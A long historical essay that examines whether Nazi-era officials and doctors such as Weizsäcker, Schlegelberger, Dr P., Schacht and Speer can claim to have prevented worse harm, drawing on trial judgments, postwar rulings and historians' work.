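The judges' own findings support the argument that they wronged Weizsäcker. They believed that he had tried to prevent the war and had stayed in office to help the opposition. They withdrew one of his two convictions within eight months. The other rested largely on a short letter from a subordinate's department about a deportation that Hitler and the police already wanted. If Weizsäcker had challenged every such letter, he might have lost the position that made him useful to the opposition.

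Powers's broader complaint does not fit this case well. Weizsäcker knew about the plan to shoot Jewish men in Serbia and stayed in his post, but the same judges acquitted him of any part in it. They convicted him over France because the SS had asked his office a question and he had approved the answer.

A better objection is that this gives great weight to how he worded his answers. In the Serbian case he said that the killings were not his ministry's business, and in the French case he said that his ministry had no objection. The victims were no better off for the first answer. The law has a reason to distinguish the two, since a court that punished silence about every known crime would convict nearly the whole civil service. But the distinction is a better guide to his legal responsibility than to how much he did for the victims.

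The argument about protecting his position is weaker than it looks, because Weizsäcker could have objected without revealing himself as an opponent. Raising legal and diplomatic difficulties was his job. In November 1941 he had warned that arresting American Jews in France would lead to reprisals against Germans abroad, and Ribbentrop agreed to release those not facing criminal charges. In March 1942 he had fewer political arguments, because no foreign power was likely to retaliate over French and stateless Jews, but he could still have objected on legal grounds.

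In July 1942 the German administration in the Netherlands proposed to strip Dutch Jews of their nationality, so that Sweden could no longer ask about them. Weizsäcker sent the proposal to his legal division, whose lawyers warned of trouble with Sweden and worse treatment for Germans in the Dutch colonies. He then suggested that the ministry could drop the plan, and the decree was never issued. The lawyers had also recommended that the police stop giving out information about deported Jews and their deaths, and the deportations from the Netherlands continued. Still, Weizsäcker had obstructed a measure against Jews through ordinary office procedure, and he remained State Secretary until the following spring.

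## Judges and doctors who took part in order to save some, and those who refused

Franz Schlegelberger could name the man who replaced him, while most officials who said that a worse man would have taken their place were guessing. He ran the justice ministry from January 1941, when the minister, Franz Gürtner, died, until 20 August 1942, when Hitler gave the post to Otto Thierack, the president of the People's Court. By October Thierack had agreed with Himmler to hand over to the SS all convicts who were Jews, Roma, Russians or Ukrainians, and Poles with more than three years to serve. One of his officials put the number marked for transfer at about 12,000. In November the police received an order stating that the courts would give up the normal prosecution of Poles, Jews and Roma and leave them to the police.

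The judges in the Justice Case, the American trial of German jurists at Nuremberg, accepted that his fear had come true, writing that there was "much truth in this" (Nuernberg Military Tribunals, 1951). They still convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and sentenced him to life imprisonment in December 1947.

### What Schlegelberger signed

To keep the police from interfering with the courts, Schlegelberger offered to carry out Hitler's wishes through the ministry. In March 1941 he asked Hitler to tell him whenever a sentence seemed wrong, so that the ministry could correct it. That year a Jewish man named Luftgas was sentenced to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted him dead, and Schlegelberger signed the order that led to his execution, according to Famous Trials, a website on historic cases.

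Schlegelberger was equally obliging to Himmler. A farmhand on trial for his life in 1940 said that a policeman called Klinzmann had beaten a confession out of him. A judge convicted Klinzmann of brutality and sentenced him to a few months in prison. After Himmler protested, Schlegelberger pardoned the policeman and had the conviction struck from his record. Himmler sent his thanks and promoted Klinzmann.

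Other measures affected far more people. In 1942 the courts convicted 61,836 people under the law against Poles and Jews, which was based on Schlegelberger's draft. In February 1942 Schlegelberger signed the decree that made the courts responsible for "Night and Fog" cases, in which the Germans secretly removed suspected resisters from occupied western Europe.

In April 1942 the acting justice minister wrote that "half-Jews" able to have children should choose between sterilisation and deportation. He was endorsing an interior ministry letter of 16 February, evidently the one that Lösener later called a ruse. If it was a ruse, the minister was either deceived by it or knowingly took part. He also wanted to exempt people with one Jewish grandparent altogether. The judges at his trial thought his ideas less brutal than his colleagues' but hardly humane.

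The judges believed that he "loathed the evil that he did", but found that he and his colleagues had held off Himmler's police by doing the "dirty work" themselves. They called it a poor excuse that the courts had killed fewer people than the SS, and wrote that using courts for such purposes harmed the state in a way that open atrocities did not. They noted that several defendants claimed to have stayed to resist the police, yet said they had not known what the police were doing.

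Thierack's record supports Schlegelberger's defense less than it seems to. In the spring of 1942 Hitler had attacked the courts for leniency, and he could appoint a harsher minister whenever he liked. By staying, Schlegelberger delayed Thierack's appointment by nineteen months at most, and in that time he accustomed the courts to taking orders about sentences. The judges wrote that he had resigned because the cruelties became too much for him, but he insisted that Hitler had released him. Hitler gave him 100,000 marks when he left.

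### The doctors and the transfer lists

Schlegelberger bargained over laws and categories of people, while some asylum doctors had to choose between individual patients. The regime killed disabled patients on the authority of a letter that Hitler signed on private notepaper in October 1939 and backdated to 1 September. The letter was never a law, and as Gruchmann (1972) points out in *Euthanasie und Justiz im Dritten Reich*, the killings remained a crime under German statutes until the regime fell.

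The programme began with the institutions filling in a form for each patient. Three assessors from a pool of forty used the forms to decide who would die, according to a report by the Niedersächsisches Sozialministerium (2018), the social affairs ministry of Lower Saxony. They looked mainly at how productive the patient was, how long he or she had been in the institution and whether recovery was likely. An office in Berlin then drew up the lists.

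The Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest criminal court, described one such case in a ruling of November 1952, which Hefendehl (2021) quotes in *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*. A man the ruling calls Dr P. took charge of several institutions in 1941, visited them and discussed with their doctors which names to strike off the transport lists. The guidelines protected mainly patients who could work, foreigners, and disabled or decorated veterans. They allowed him to remove about 5 per cent of the names, but he removed 25 to 30 per cent. He gave the instructions for transporting the others to Hadamar, where the staff gassed them.

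For every 1,000 patients on the lists, the percentages work out as follows.

| Conduct of the man checking the lists | Struck off | Sent to Hadamar |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the guidelines | 50 | 950 |
| Does what Dr P. did | 250–300 | 700–750 |

Dr P. spared 200 to 250 more people in every 1,000 than an obedient successor would have. This assumes that the successor would have used his full 5 per cent, and that Berlin did not fill the empty places with other patients. Dr P. also sent some patients home or to church institutions, saved 30 to 40 young people at Marsberg by falsely certifying that they could be educated, and had 200 patients brought back from Hesse. Few officials who claimed to have prevented worse harm could offer evidence this good. But he also helped send at least twice as many people to Hadamar as he struck off the lists.

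The federal judges held that he had knowingly assisted murder. Any private disapproval he may have felt made no difference. His wish to prevent as many killings as he could made no difference either, because he had still decided against the patients he left on the lists.

### How the courts treated the collision of duties

Under German criminal law, a court decides first whether an act was wrong and then whether the person deserves blame for it. A court could therefore spare such doctors in several ways, and German lawyers tried four of them.

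| Ground | Was taking part wrong? | Does the doctor deserve blame? | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | No | No | Münster jury court, 1948 |
| Waiver of punishment | Yes | The court does not have to clear him of blame | Supreme Court for the British Zone, 1949 |
| Excuse | Yes | No | Hans Welzel and most later scholars |
| Mistake about the law | Yes | No, if he could not have avoided the mistake | Federal Court of Justice, 1952 |

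The Münster court acquitted three doctors who had taken part in the killing of about 1,000 people. It reasoned that the doctors had faced conflicting duties and could weigh the lives they saved against the lives they gave up. The Supreme Court for the British Zone, the highest court in that part of occupied Germany, overturned the ruling on 5 March 1949, holding that human lives are of equal value and judges may not offset them against each other.

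Any of these grounds could free the doctor, but it still mattered which one applied. A justified act is lawful, so nobody has the right to use force to stop it. Hefendehl makes this point about a pilot who shoots down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. If the law only excuses the pilot, others may still defend the passengers. By the same logic, if Dr P.'s transports had been justified, a nurse who hid a patient from the bus would have been obstructing a lawful act.

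The British Zone judges nevertheless thought that some of these doctors should go free, so they created a personal exemption from punishment, under which the act remained a crime. According to *Dokumentation des Rechts und der Justiz in Westdeutschland* (1955), a hostile East German account, a doctor qualified only if he disapproved of the killings and took part solely to prevent, disrupt and limit them as far as he could. The account put the word "saved" in quotation marks and treated the doctrine as a way to rehabilitate Nazi criminals. That was propaganda, but a doctor who had struck off a few names did have an obvious reason to say he had been sabotaging the killings.

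Hans Welzel, a leading professor of criminal law, proposed an excuse instead. He argued that the doctors had acted wrongly, but that the law could not blame people for choosing the course that saved some patients when every alternative also broke a serious duty. This avoided calling a man guilty of helping to murder and then declining to punish him. Ohlenroth (2020), in *Der Oberste Gerichtshof für die Britische Zone und die Aufarbeitung von NS-Unrecht*, records that the British Zone judges kept to their waiver when they ruled on a similar case from the Rhineland in July 1949, but that an excuse like Welzel's became the prevailing view among scholars.

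Welzel's excuse for the doctors needed a separate justification, because the German code excuses someone who commits a crime to avert danger only if the danger threatens that person, a relative or someone close. The patients were strangers to the doctors. Hefendehl argues that the law can extend the excuse because there is no need to deter people from working against a criminal regime, which many would consider a moral duty.

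Other scholars illustrate the limit of this excuse with the example of a railway official who diverts a train from a damaged track and kills two workers on another line. Claus Roxin and Luís Greco refuse to excuse him, because the workers were safe until he acted. Dr P.'s patients, by contrast, were already on the lists. By the same reasoning, a doctor who added one patient's name in exchange for removing another's would have no excuse, even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

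The Federal Court of Justice abandoned the waiver in 1952 and relied instead on mistake about the law. A doctor who really intended to save patients might have believed, through no fault of his own, that taking part was right. But he might have fully understood that he was helping to kill people, and this approach gives him no defence unless he was confused about that.

The Rhineland case concerned Walter Creutz, a medical officer in the provincial administration, and other doctors. The Düsseldorf court acquitted Creutz in 1948. After the British Zone judges intervened, it acquitted him again in January 1950 and resisted using their waiver. The court found that he had done his best to sabotage the programme and had saved up to 3,000 patients. *Walter Creutz und die „Euthanasie“ in der Rheinprovinz* (2013) links this finding to his long reputation as one of the few psychiatrists who actively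 opposed the killings.

Hellmuth von Weber, a professor of criminal law in Bonn, defended people who took part in order to save some in a 1948 article, quoted in the eighth volume of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal records. He argued that staying and limiting the harm often took more courage than leaving. He also rejected the objection, which Arendt later made, that the crime would have been impossible if every subordinate had refused. His reason was that a criminal court judges one person. But what one refusal could achieve depended partly on the powers of the person refusing.

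### Lothar Kreyssig's injunctions

Kreyssig was a guardianship judge in Brandenburg, so he was legally responsible for people in institutions. In 1940 he realised that patients were being taken away and killed, and in July he protested to Gürtner. He then issued injunctions forbidding institutions to transfer his wards, refused to withdraw the injunctions, and tried to have the organisers prosecuted.

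Gürtner also had doubts and had asked the Reich Chancellery that same month either to legalise the killings or to stop them. In August he received a photocopy of Hitler's letter and gave up. He told Kreyssig that a judge who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain in office. Kreyssig did not accept it, and the ministry put him on leave. In 1942 the regime retired him with a pension.

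Kreyssig did not stop the programme, and Dr P. probably saved more people. But ordinary legal work was already causing trouble for the programme. In March 1941 Schlegelberger reported to the Reich Chancellery that guardianship judges could not find their wards and that prosecutors were bringing charges against people who turned out to be dead. The next month he told a meeting of the country's senior judges and prosecutors that the killings were legal, so that they would not obstruct them by mistake. A few dozen judges like Kreyssig might have made the secret very hard to keep. Schlegelberger, who said he had stayed to protect the courts, made it less likely that others would follow Kreyssig's example.

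### Kitterman's study of people who refused to kill

Kreyssig lost his post but not his life or liberty. The judges who tried Weizsäcker had dismissed duress as a defense for ministry officials, but soldiers and policemen ordered to shoot people could more plausibly claim that they feared execution if they refused.

David Kitterman, a historian at Northern Arizona University, collected cases of Germans who refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war. In 1995 he told a conference that he had found 135 such individuals or groups and that none had died for refusing, according to the Deseret News article *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*. An earlier version of the study, from 1988, covered 85 cases, and Kitterman found no bad consequences in more than half of them.

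In November 1941 Klaus Hornig, a Catholic officer, refused to take part in executing 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He cited paragraph 47 of the military code, which he read as allowing soldiers to refuse an order they recognised as illegal. He also shouted at the killers to stop and taught his men that they could refuse. The authorities charged him with inciting mutiny as well as disobedience, and he ended up in a concentration camp, one of the worst outcomes among those who refused. His case suggests that encouraging others to refuse was more dangerous than refusing quietly, though one case cannot establish that.

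The 135 cases are not a random sample. Someone shot on the spot for refusing might have left no record, or might have been recorded as a deserter or mutineer. Even in a random sample of 135 independent cases, finding no deaths would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But defendants and their lawyers had every reason to look for a man executed for refusing, so they are unlikely to have missed many such cases.

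The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that refusal meant certain death. It is much weaker evidence of what a frightened soldier believed at the time, and a sincere fear could still reduce his blame. It also does not address the defence that taking part prevented something worse, since the victims usually died anyway when one man refused to shoot.

In October 1941 a German battalion commander ordered three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* reports that the first complied at once and the second reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings and went to his office. A German court later tried him and the sergeant for murder.

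## Technical expertise as a defence: Hjalmar Schacht and Albert Speer

Hjalmar Schacht, who ran Germany's central bank, and Albert Speer, its wartime armaments minister, could claim to have been much further from the killing than the company commander who left the shooting to his sergeant and went to his office. Both said they had been experts doing a necessary job. On this view, any government needs someone to look after the currency or organise production, and the expert is responsible for doing that well, while politicians are responsible for how they use the result. Heisenberg's defence of physics was similar, and economists who worked for later dictatorships made the same argument.

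An official who says he only did a technical job denies responsibility for the policy, so he does not need to show what a replacement would have done. This differs from the defence that he prevented worse, in which he admits that he knew the policy was bad and asks for credit for changing it. The two defences are difficult to combine, because the more he knew about the danger, the harder it is to believe that he thought only about interest rates or tank production. Schacht and Speer nevertheless used both. Each described himself as an expert in the early years and an opponent later, so the strength of his defence depends largely on when he changed and what he did afterwards.

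### How the Mefo bills worked

Schacht was already famous in 1933. As currency commissioner he had helped end the hyperinflation of 1923, and then run the central bank, the Reichsbank, until 1930. He never joined the Nazi Party, but in November 1932 he backed a petition from industrialists and bankers that asked Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, and in February 1933 he helped raise money from about 25 industrialists for the party's election campaign. Verwaltungsgericht Potsdam's *VG 1 K 1790/10* (2012), a ruling on a compensation claim by his daughters, puts the payments into the campaign account at 2,071,000 marks, including 125,000 from Schacht himself.

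Hitler reappointed Schacht president of the Reichsbank in March 1933. The outgoing president, Hans Luther, had offered 100 million marks for rearmament, the most the law allowed the bank to lend the state. Hitler wanted billions, and he wanted the spending hidden because the Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms. Schacht's solution relied on the bank's power to buy commercial bills, which are firms' written promises to pay for goods later.

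1. Five large companies founded the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Company), or Mefo, with a capital of 1 million marks. Staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it, and it did no research.
2. An arms manufacturer delivered its goods and, instead of asking the army for cash, drew a bill that made Mefo the debtor.
3. The manufacturer sold the bill to a bank for slightly less than its face value and so got its money at once.
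4. The bank could keep the bill and earn interest, or sell it to the Reichsbank, which had promised to buy it. The Reich guaranteed the debt.
5. The bills formally fell due after a few months, but extensions allowed them to run for up to five years.

The army got its weapons and the manufacturer was paid, but the debt appeared in neither the budget nor the Reichsbank's published statements. By the time Schacht stopped the scheme in the spring of 1938, Mefo had taken on 12 billion marks of bills, 12,000 times its capital.

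The scheme mattered most in the early years. In a memorandum to Hitler of May 1935, Schacht put the armament bills at 2,374 million marks, while the regular budget had given the armed forces only 1,850 million over the previous two financial years. He added that the bank had invested foreigners' deposits in armament bills, and that "our armaments are also financed partly with the credits of our political opponents". The bills were less important over the whole period before the war. The historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, estimates the total cost at more than 60 billion marks. The 12 billion in bills would be about a fifth of that.

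People have often called Schacht a financial wizard. *The Mefo Operation* (Haas, Reimer and colleagues, 2024) treats this reputation as a myth and describes Mefo as a way for the state to borrow through an agency that did not appear in its accounts. It also finds that the scheme did not go as Schacht had planned, because the bills ended up on the Reichsbank's books and stayed there until the state collapsed in 1945.

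In his closing speech at Nuremberg, *Final statement Hjalmar Schacht*, Schacht said that unemployment had fallen from seven million to zero. He said that by 1938 the state had enough revenue to repay the bank, and that Hitler's refusal to do so was a fraud he could not have foreseen. He insisted that he had not stained his hands with "one single illegal or immoral act". He may have kept to the letter of the banking law, but only by designing a way around it. Any government needs a sound currency, and most would like full employment, but a dummy company that concealed forbidden weapons served the Nazi government in particular, so it is a poor example of a neutral function.

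### From the Four Year Plan to the concentration camp

By 1936 Schacht thought the state was borrowing too much and using up its foreign currency. Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of raw materials that April and, in October, of a Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war. Göring wanted to produce synthetic substitutes for imported materials at almost any price. Schacht considered much of this uneconomic and wanted slower rearmament and tighter credit. He lost the argument and in November 1937 resigned as economics minister and plenipotentiary for the war economy.

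Schacht stayed at the Reichsbank for another fourteen months. At the end of 1938 he refused the finance minister a special credit to pay civil servants. In a report sent to Hitler on 7 January 1939, the bank's directors called for drastic cuts in arms spending and a balanced budget as the only way to prevent inflation. Hitler dismissed him about two weeks later. Schacht's successor, Walther Funk, later set up a fund of 12 million marks for the SS to build factories that used concentration camp labour.

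The report of January 1939 is good evidence that Schacht tried to restrain the regime, because it was written at the time and led to his dismissal. But its argument was about inflation, so it does not show whether he objected to a war or only to the cost. Weizsäcker's warnings to Ribbentrop have the same limitation.

Schacht also stayed in the government as minister without portfolio until January 1943, when Hitler removed him because of his "whole attitude during the present fateful fight". By early 1938 he was meeting generals and officials who wanted to get rid of Hitler. Yet in March 1938, after the annexation of Austria, he had the staff of the Austrian central bank swear loyalty to Hitler and promised them that the Reichsbank would stay Nazi for as long as he had anything to do with it. That November, three weeks after the pogrom against German Jews, he said publicly that measures in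 a time of struggle were often rough. He later said that he had made such speeches as camouflage.

The police arrested Schacht on 23 July 1944, three days after the attempt on Hitler's life, and he spent the rest of the war in concentration camps. USHMM's *Hjalmar Schacht* gives his contacts with conservative members of the resistance as the reason. The administrative court in Potsdam (Verwaltungsgericht Potsdam) counted him among the thousands of prominent people whom the regime rounded up without evidence in Operation *Gewitter* (thunderstorm). That operation came a month later, so the museum's explanation is more likely. But the court did find that Schacht had known about the plot in advance, since he moved his children to safety in Bavaria on 17 July, though it also found that he had taken no part in preparing it.

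### Why Nuremberg acquitted him

The prosecution charged Schacht only with conspiracy and crimes against peace. The International Military Tribunal agreed that he had been a central figure in rearmament and that his early work had made Germany's rapid rise as a military power possible. But it held in its judgment that "rearmament of itself is not criminal under the Charter". Schacht was guilty only if he had armed Germany as part of a plan to wage aggressive war, so the prosecution had to show that he knew of such a plan.

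In Schacht's favour, Germany would not have been ready for a general European war if Hitler had followed his advice after 1936, and Hitler's inner circle was openly hostile to Schacht. But the judges thought that his knowledge of German finance put him "in a peculiarly good position to understand" that the scale of rearmament spending made sense only if war was the aim. His expertise counted against him, because a less able banker could more plausibly have missed this. The judges decided that the prosecution had not proved beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew of the plans for aggressive war, and they acquitted him in October 1946.

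The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, dissented. He argued that Schacht must have known what the weapons were for, because there were so many of them and so many were bombers and heavy tanks. He cited Schacht's remark to an American consul in 1935 that Germany would take colonies by force if it could not get them by negotiation. He also denied that the resignations had anything to do with opposition to war. Three weeks before leaving the economics ministry, Schacht had written to Göring that he did not think their opinions on economic policy could differ, and a deputy at the Reichsbank testified that Schacht had wanted to escape a dangerous financial situation of his own making.

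The last point is the most damaging because it gives a selfish motive for conduct that Schacht presented as resistance. Other parts of Nikitchenko's dissent went beyond the evidence. He wrote that Schacht made contact with the opposition only in 1943, but the Potsdam judges, who otherwise judged Schacht harshly, dated those contacts at least five years earlier. Neither the weapons nor the boast about colonies proves that Schacht knew of a particular plan for war in Europe.

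Schacht's acquittal left most of the moral questions open. Nobody had charged him with war crimes or crimes against humanity, and helping to set up a dictatorship was not a crime under the Charter. The judges recorded his claim that he had tried to slow rearmament and then plotted against Hitler, but they did not rule on all of it. The narrow ruling was useful to other defendants. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried directors of the chemical company IG Farben quoted it and acquitted them all of preparing aggressive war.

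### Seven more rulings on the same man

German authorities then spent decades deciding what sort of person Schacht had been.

| Date | Body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Denazification panel, Stuttgart | Main offender; eight years in a labour camp |
| September 1948 | Appeal panel | Exonerated |
| November 1948 | State denazification ministry | Exoneration annulled, because he had moved out of the panel's area |
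| February 1949 | Appeal panel, Ludwigsburg | Main offender again; eight years confirmed |
| Later that month | State denazification ministry | Sentence lifted |
| September 1950 | Denazification panel, Lüneburg | Exonerated |
| April 2012 | Administrative court, Potsdam | Considerable support for the Nazi system |

The source for the two rulings of February 1949 is a pair of brief press reports, Grey River Argus' *Schact to Serve Eight-year Sentence* (1949) and Press' *Sentence on Dr. Schacht* (1949). The Potsdam court's chronology omits both rulings. By then Schacht was ignoring summonses. In three years the panels put him twice in the worst category and twice in the best, largely on the same facts, so a certificate of exoneration is weak evidence about anyone's conduct.

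The 2012 case gave the fullest answer to both of Schacht's defences. After German reunification, his daughters sought compensation for an estate of about 550 hectares that the authorities in the Soviet zone had confiscated in 1946. The law denies payment to the heirs of anyone who gave the Nazi system considerable support. The daughters argued that ending mass unemployment had been a patriotic achievement unconnected to Nazism, that their father had joined the government to moderate its policy, and that his later resistance cancelled out whatever he had done before.

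In *Ausschluss von Ausgleichsleistung* (2010), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, addressed the first two arguments together. The court held that a person can pursue his own political aims while knowingly promoting someone else's. It therefore made no difference whether Schacht wanted to repair the economy or restrain Hitler, as long as he understood that his work was strengthening the regime.

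On the third argument the federal judges were more generous. They sent the case back because the Potsdam court had at first refused to consider his resistance. They held that a man who had done so much for the regime could make up for it only by acts against it of at least equal weight. The acts did not have to succeed, since otherwise the failure of the July plot would have counted against the plotters. Private dislike of the regime and support that weakened over time did not count. As an example of someone who could pass, the judges cited a 1961 ruling by another federal court. It had accepted that an official who worked for years on the Gestapo's Jewish desk might still qualify if he had constantly broken his duties to help the victims and had hindered the persecution more than he had advanced it.

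The Potsdam Administrative Court found that Schacht did not pass the test because he had relied on the army to act and had never gone beyond talking. It counted his camouflage speeches as further support for the regime, since the public heard only praise for Hitler. The judges also adopted the comparison made by the prosecutor in his denazification case, between Schacht and a man who supplies the petrol for an arson attack and later, beside the smoking ruins, advises bystanders to fetch water.

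This is a civil court's test for paying compensation, and it would be too strict for judging criminal guilt. But it is a sensible way to judge the claim to have prevented worse, because it compares the help and the harm directly. It also takes account of what Schacht said about the Jews. In a broadcast speech in August 1935, he complained about Nazis who smeared shop windows at night, but he said that their aim was right and that the state had to pursue it by law. A month later he told a representative of the American president that the new Nuremberg Laws gave the Jews protection. Lösener, who drafted those laws, believed much the same.

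### Speer's account of himself

Speer was Hitler's architect and friend before he became a minister. He directed the rebuilding of Berlin from 1937. In February 1942, after Fritz Todt died in a plane crash, Hitler made Speer, then 36, armaments minister. In a September 1944 letter to Hitler, Speer called his task "unpolitical".

At Nuremberg, Speer was almost the only defendant to accept a share of responsibility for what the government had done. He accepted it as a leader, for the regime as a whole, but denied having known about the murder of the Jews. In his final statement he warned about modern technology, which he said had allowed one man to control millions. He also testified that in early 1945 he had planned to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the ventilation of his bunker. A colleague confirmed that Speer had asked him about gas, but the plan went no further.

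The judges acquitted Speer of planning and waging aggressive war, because the wars were already under way when he took over arms production. They convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity for his part in the forced labour programme. Speer estimated how many workers his industries needed, and Fritz Sauckel, the commissioner for labour, obtained them. Speer knew that Sauckel was using force. In January 1944 he attended a meeting with Hitler that set a target of at least four million new workers from the occupied countries. That March, Sauckel told another meeting that fewer than 200,000 of the five million foreign workers who had arrived in Germany had come voluntarily. By that summer foreign civilians and prisoners of war made up about a quarter of the German workforce.

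Speer's remarks to officials are hard to reconcile with the image of a detached technician. In October 1942 he complained that many forced labourers were only pretending to be sick and added that there was "nothing to be said against SS and police taking drastic steps", including sending them to concentration camps. In December 1943 he visited the tunnels where prisoners were building a factory for V-2 rockets. About a third of the roughly 60,000 people whom the SS sent to this group of camps, Mittelbau-Dora, died. A week after the visit, Speer wrote to congratulate the SS engineer in charge on how fast the work was going. He later described the conditions as barbarous and said he had tried to improve them.

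Speer had let factories in occupied countries make goods for Germany, which protected their workers from deportation. The judges called this system illegal as well, but accepted in mitigation that it had kept many people in their homes. Three of the eight judges at first wanted to execute him, but the tribunal settled on twenty years, which he served in full. The Allies hanged Sauckel, who had supplied the workers Speer requested.

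### The demolition orders

On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. Speer had already argued in a memorandum that the economy would collapse within weeks and that the government had no right to destroy what the people would need afterwards. According to Speer, Hitler replied that if the war was lost the nation was lost too, and that there was no need to worry about how it would survive.

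Speer travelled to the Ruhr and other threatened areas and urged officers, officials and factory managers not to obey the demolition orders. At the end of March he got Hitler to return control of the demolitions to his ministry. He then issued instructions to disable plants by removing essential parts, which left the buildings and machines intact. He had used the same method in the west in 1944, when he persuaded Hitler that Germany would soon reconquer the factories and want to use them.

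Speer's sabotage of Hitler's scorched-earth policy is the best evidence of real restraint in either man's case. Letters and orders from the time support it, and it is hard to explain as loyalty once Hitler had given his order. The Nuremberg judges accepted that Speer had sabotaged the policy "at considerable personal risk". There is also unusually good reason to think that a replacement would not have done the same, because Karl-Otto Saur, the deputy whom Hitler named as armaments minister in his will, was far more obedient.

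Historians have since given Speer less credit for the achievement without dismissing it. Many army commanders, mayors, managers and workers also refused to blow up their own bridges and power stations, and in many places the Allies arrived first. In 2003 Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a forgotten memorandum of 18 March 1945, in which Speer recommended drastic measures to hold the enemy at the Rhine and the Oder. He hoped a few more weeks of stubborn resistance might win the enemy's respect. So he was proposing to prolong the fighting in the same week that he was trying to save Germany's industry. The rescue mostly benefited Germans after the war, and did much less for the foreign labourers and prisoners still working in his factories that spring.

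### What the documents showed

Speer left prison in 1966 and published *Inside the Third Reich* in German three years later. He wrote that in 1944 a friend, the regional party leader Karl Hanke, had advised him never to visit a concentration camp in Upper Silesia. Speer assumed that Hanke meant Auschwitz, and said he had asked no questions because he did not want to know. In this confession, which impressed readers, Speer admitted a moral failure and also dated his first serious suspicion to the second half of the war.

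Speer's friend Rudolf Wolters provided the material that first seriously undermined this account. Wolters had kept an official chronicle of Speer's offices during the war, and in 1969 Speer gave the German federal archive a copy from which Wolters had removed compromising passages. The two men later fell out, and Wolters showed the full version to the historian Matthias Schmidt, who published *Albert Speer: The End of a Myth* in 1982, a year after Speer's death.

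The missing passages dealt with Berlin's Jews. Speer's building office needed flats for tenants whose homes stood in the way of his new avenues. In September 1938 he proposed, on his own initiative, evicting Jews from large apartments, and from 1939 his staff registered Jewish homes and cleared them district by district. The chronicle gives totals of nearly 24,000 flats and 75,000 people. Speer followed the work personally, asking a subordinate in November 1940 how the clearance of 1,000 Jewish flats was going. When the deportations from Berlin began in October 1941, his office distributed the homes left empty.

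The Hanke story has a similar weakness. On 15 September 1942 Speer met Oswald Pohl, who ran the economic side of the concentration camps. Pohl reported to Himmler the next day that Speer had approved in full the enlargement of Auschwitz to hold 132,000 people, with 13.7 million marks of construction and about 300 barracks. In May 1943 two of Speer's officials inspected Auschwitz, and Speer allotted the SS more building steel. These papers prove that he had known the camp by name, and had been supplying it, for nearly two years before Hanke's warning, though they do not prove that he knew about the gas chambers.

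The dispute about Speer's knowledge of the genocide centred on a conference in Posen. On 6 October 1943, Himmler told the party's regional leaders there plainly that the SS was killing the Jews, including women and children. Speer had addressed the same conference that morning. In 1971 the historian Erich Goldhagen pointed out that Himmler had at one point spoken to Speer as though Speer were in the room, but Goldhagen damaged his case by also quoting a sentence that Himmler had not said. Speer answered that he had left at midday, and he collected statements from two witnesses to support him.

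In December 1971 Speer wrote privately to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance leader, that there was no doubt he had been present when Himmler announced that all the Jews would be killed. The letter came to light in 2007. It is strong evidence because it contradicted the public defence he was preparing in those same months, and he had nothing to gain from the admission.

Gitta Sereny had reached a similar conclusion about Speer's knowledge before the letter appeared. For *Albert Speer: His Battle with Truth* (1995) she interviewed him at length and spoke to many people who had known him. She thought that he had known about the murders and had spent decades partly hiding this from himself. She gave great weight to his 1977 statement that his main guilt lay in his tacit acceptance of the persecution and murder of millions of Jews. Magnus Brechtken's *Albert Speer: Eine deutsche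 Karriere* (2017) is much less sympathetic. Brechtken presents Speer as a committed Nazi who skilfully managed his own reputation, and criticises Sereny and others for relying on conversations with him when they could have consulted the files. Sereny may be right about Speer's inner conflict, which archives would hardly record, but Brechtken's method is clearly better for establishing what he did in office.

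### Why the early judgments were milder

The court in 1946 did not have the full chronicle or the letter, and the prosecution's case against Speer focused on forced labour. He also made a good impression compared with defendants who denied everything or blamed Himmler. He had helped American investigators study the effects of bombing, and he spoke like an educated professional whom the judges could understand.

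Speer's later success depended more on his readers. Brechtken stresses that Speer was useful to Germans of his generation, because if a minister so close to Hitler had not known about the murders, nobody could expect an ordinary person to have known. The publisher Wolf Jobst Siedler and the journalist Joachim Fest helped him shape his memoirs, which other writers then used as a source. Many of the documents that contradicted him were already in archives.

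The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper criticised Speer without these documents in *The Last Days of Hitler* (1947). He admired Speer's intelligence and believed much of what he said, but called him "the real criminal of Nazi Germany" because Speer had understood what was happening around him and had treated politics as not his concern. Trevor-Roper accepted the story of the unpolitical expert and condemned him for it. Later research went further and showed that much of the story was false.

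### What their skill added

Speer's reputation as an expert rested on an "armaments miracle". His ministry's index of arms production rose from 100 at the beginning of 1942 to 322 in July 1944. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the index overstates his achievement. It starts from a low point in production, and much of the growth came from factories that others had begun building before he took office, from larger allocations of steel, and from Sauckel's forced labour. Todt had already started to reorganise production, and for most of the period the air force ran its own aircraft programme under Erhard Milch. Tooze also shows that Speer used the figures as propaganda to persuade Germans that they could still win the war.

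If Tooze is right, Speer mainly supplied energy, access to Hitler and public confidence, and another competent minister would have produced much of the same weaponry. This makes Speer a less remarkable manager, but it also reduces the harm that he alone added. Speer could not claim to have worked miracles without accepting that his talent prolonged the war, and his critics cannot accuse him of prolonging it through exceptional talent if they accept Tooze's account. In either case, the forced labourers suffered under him, and he still bears responsibility for requesting them.

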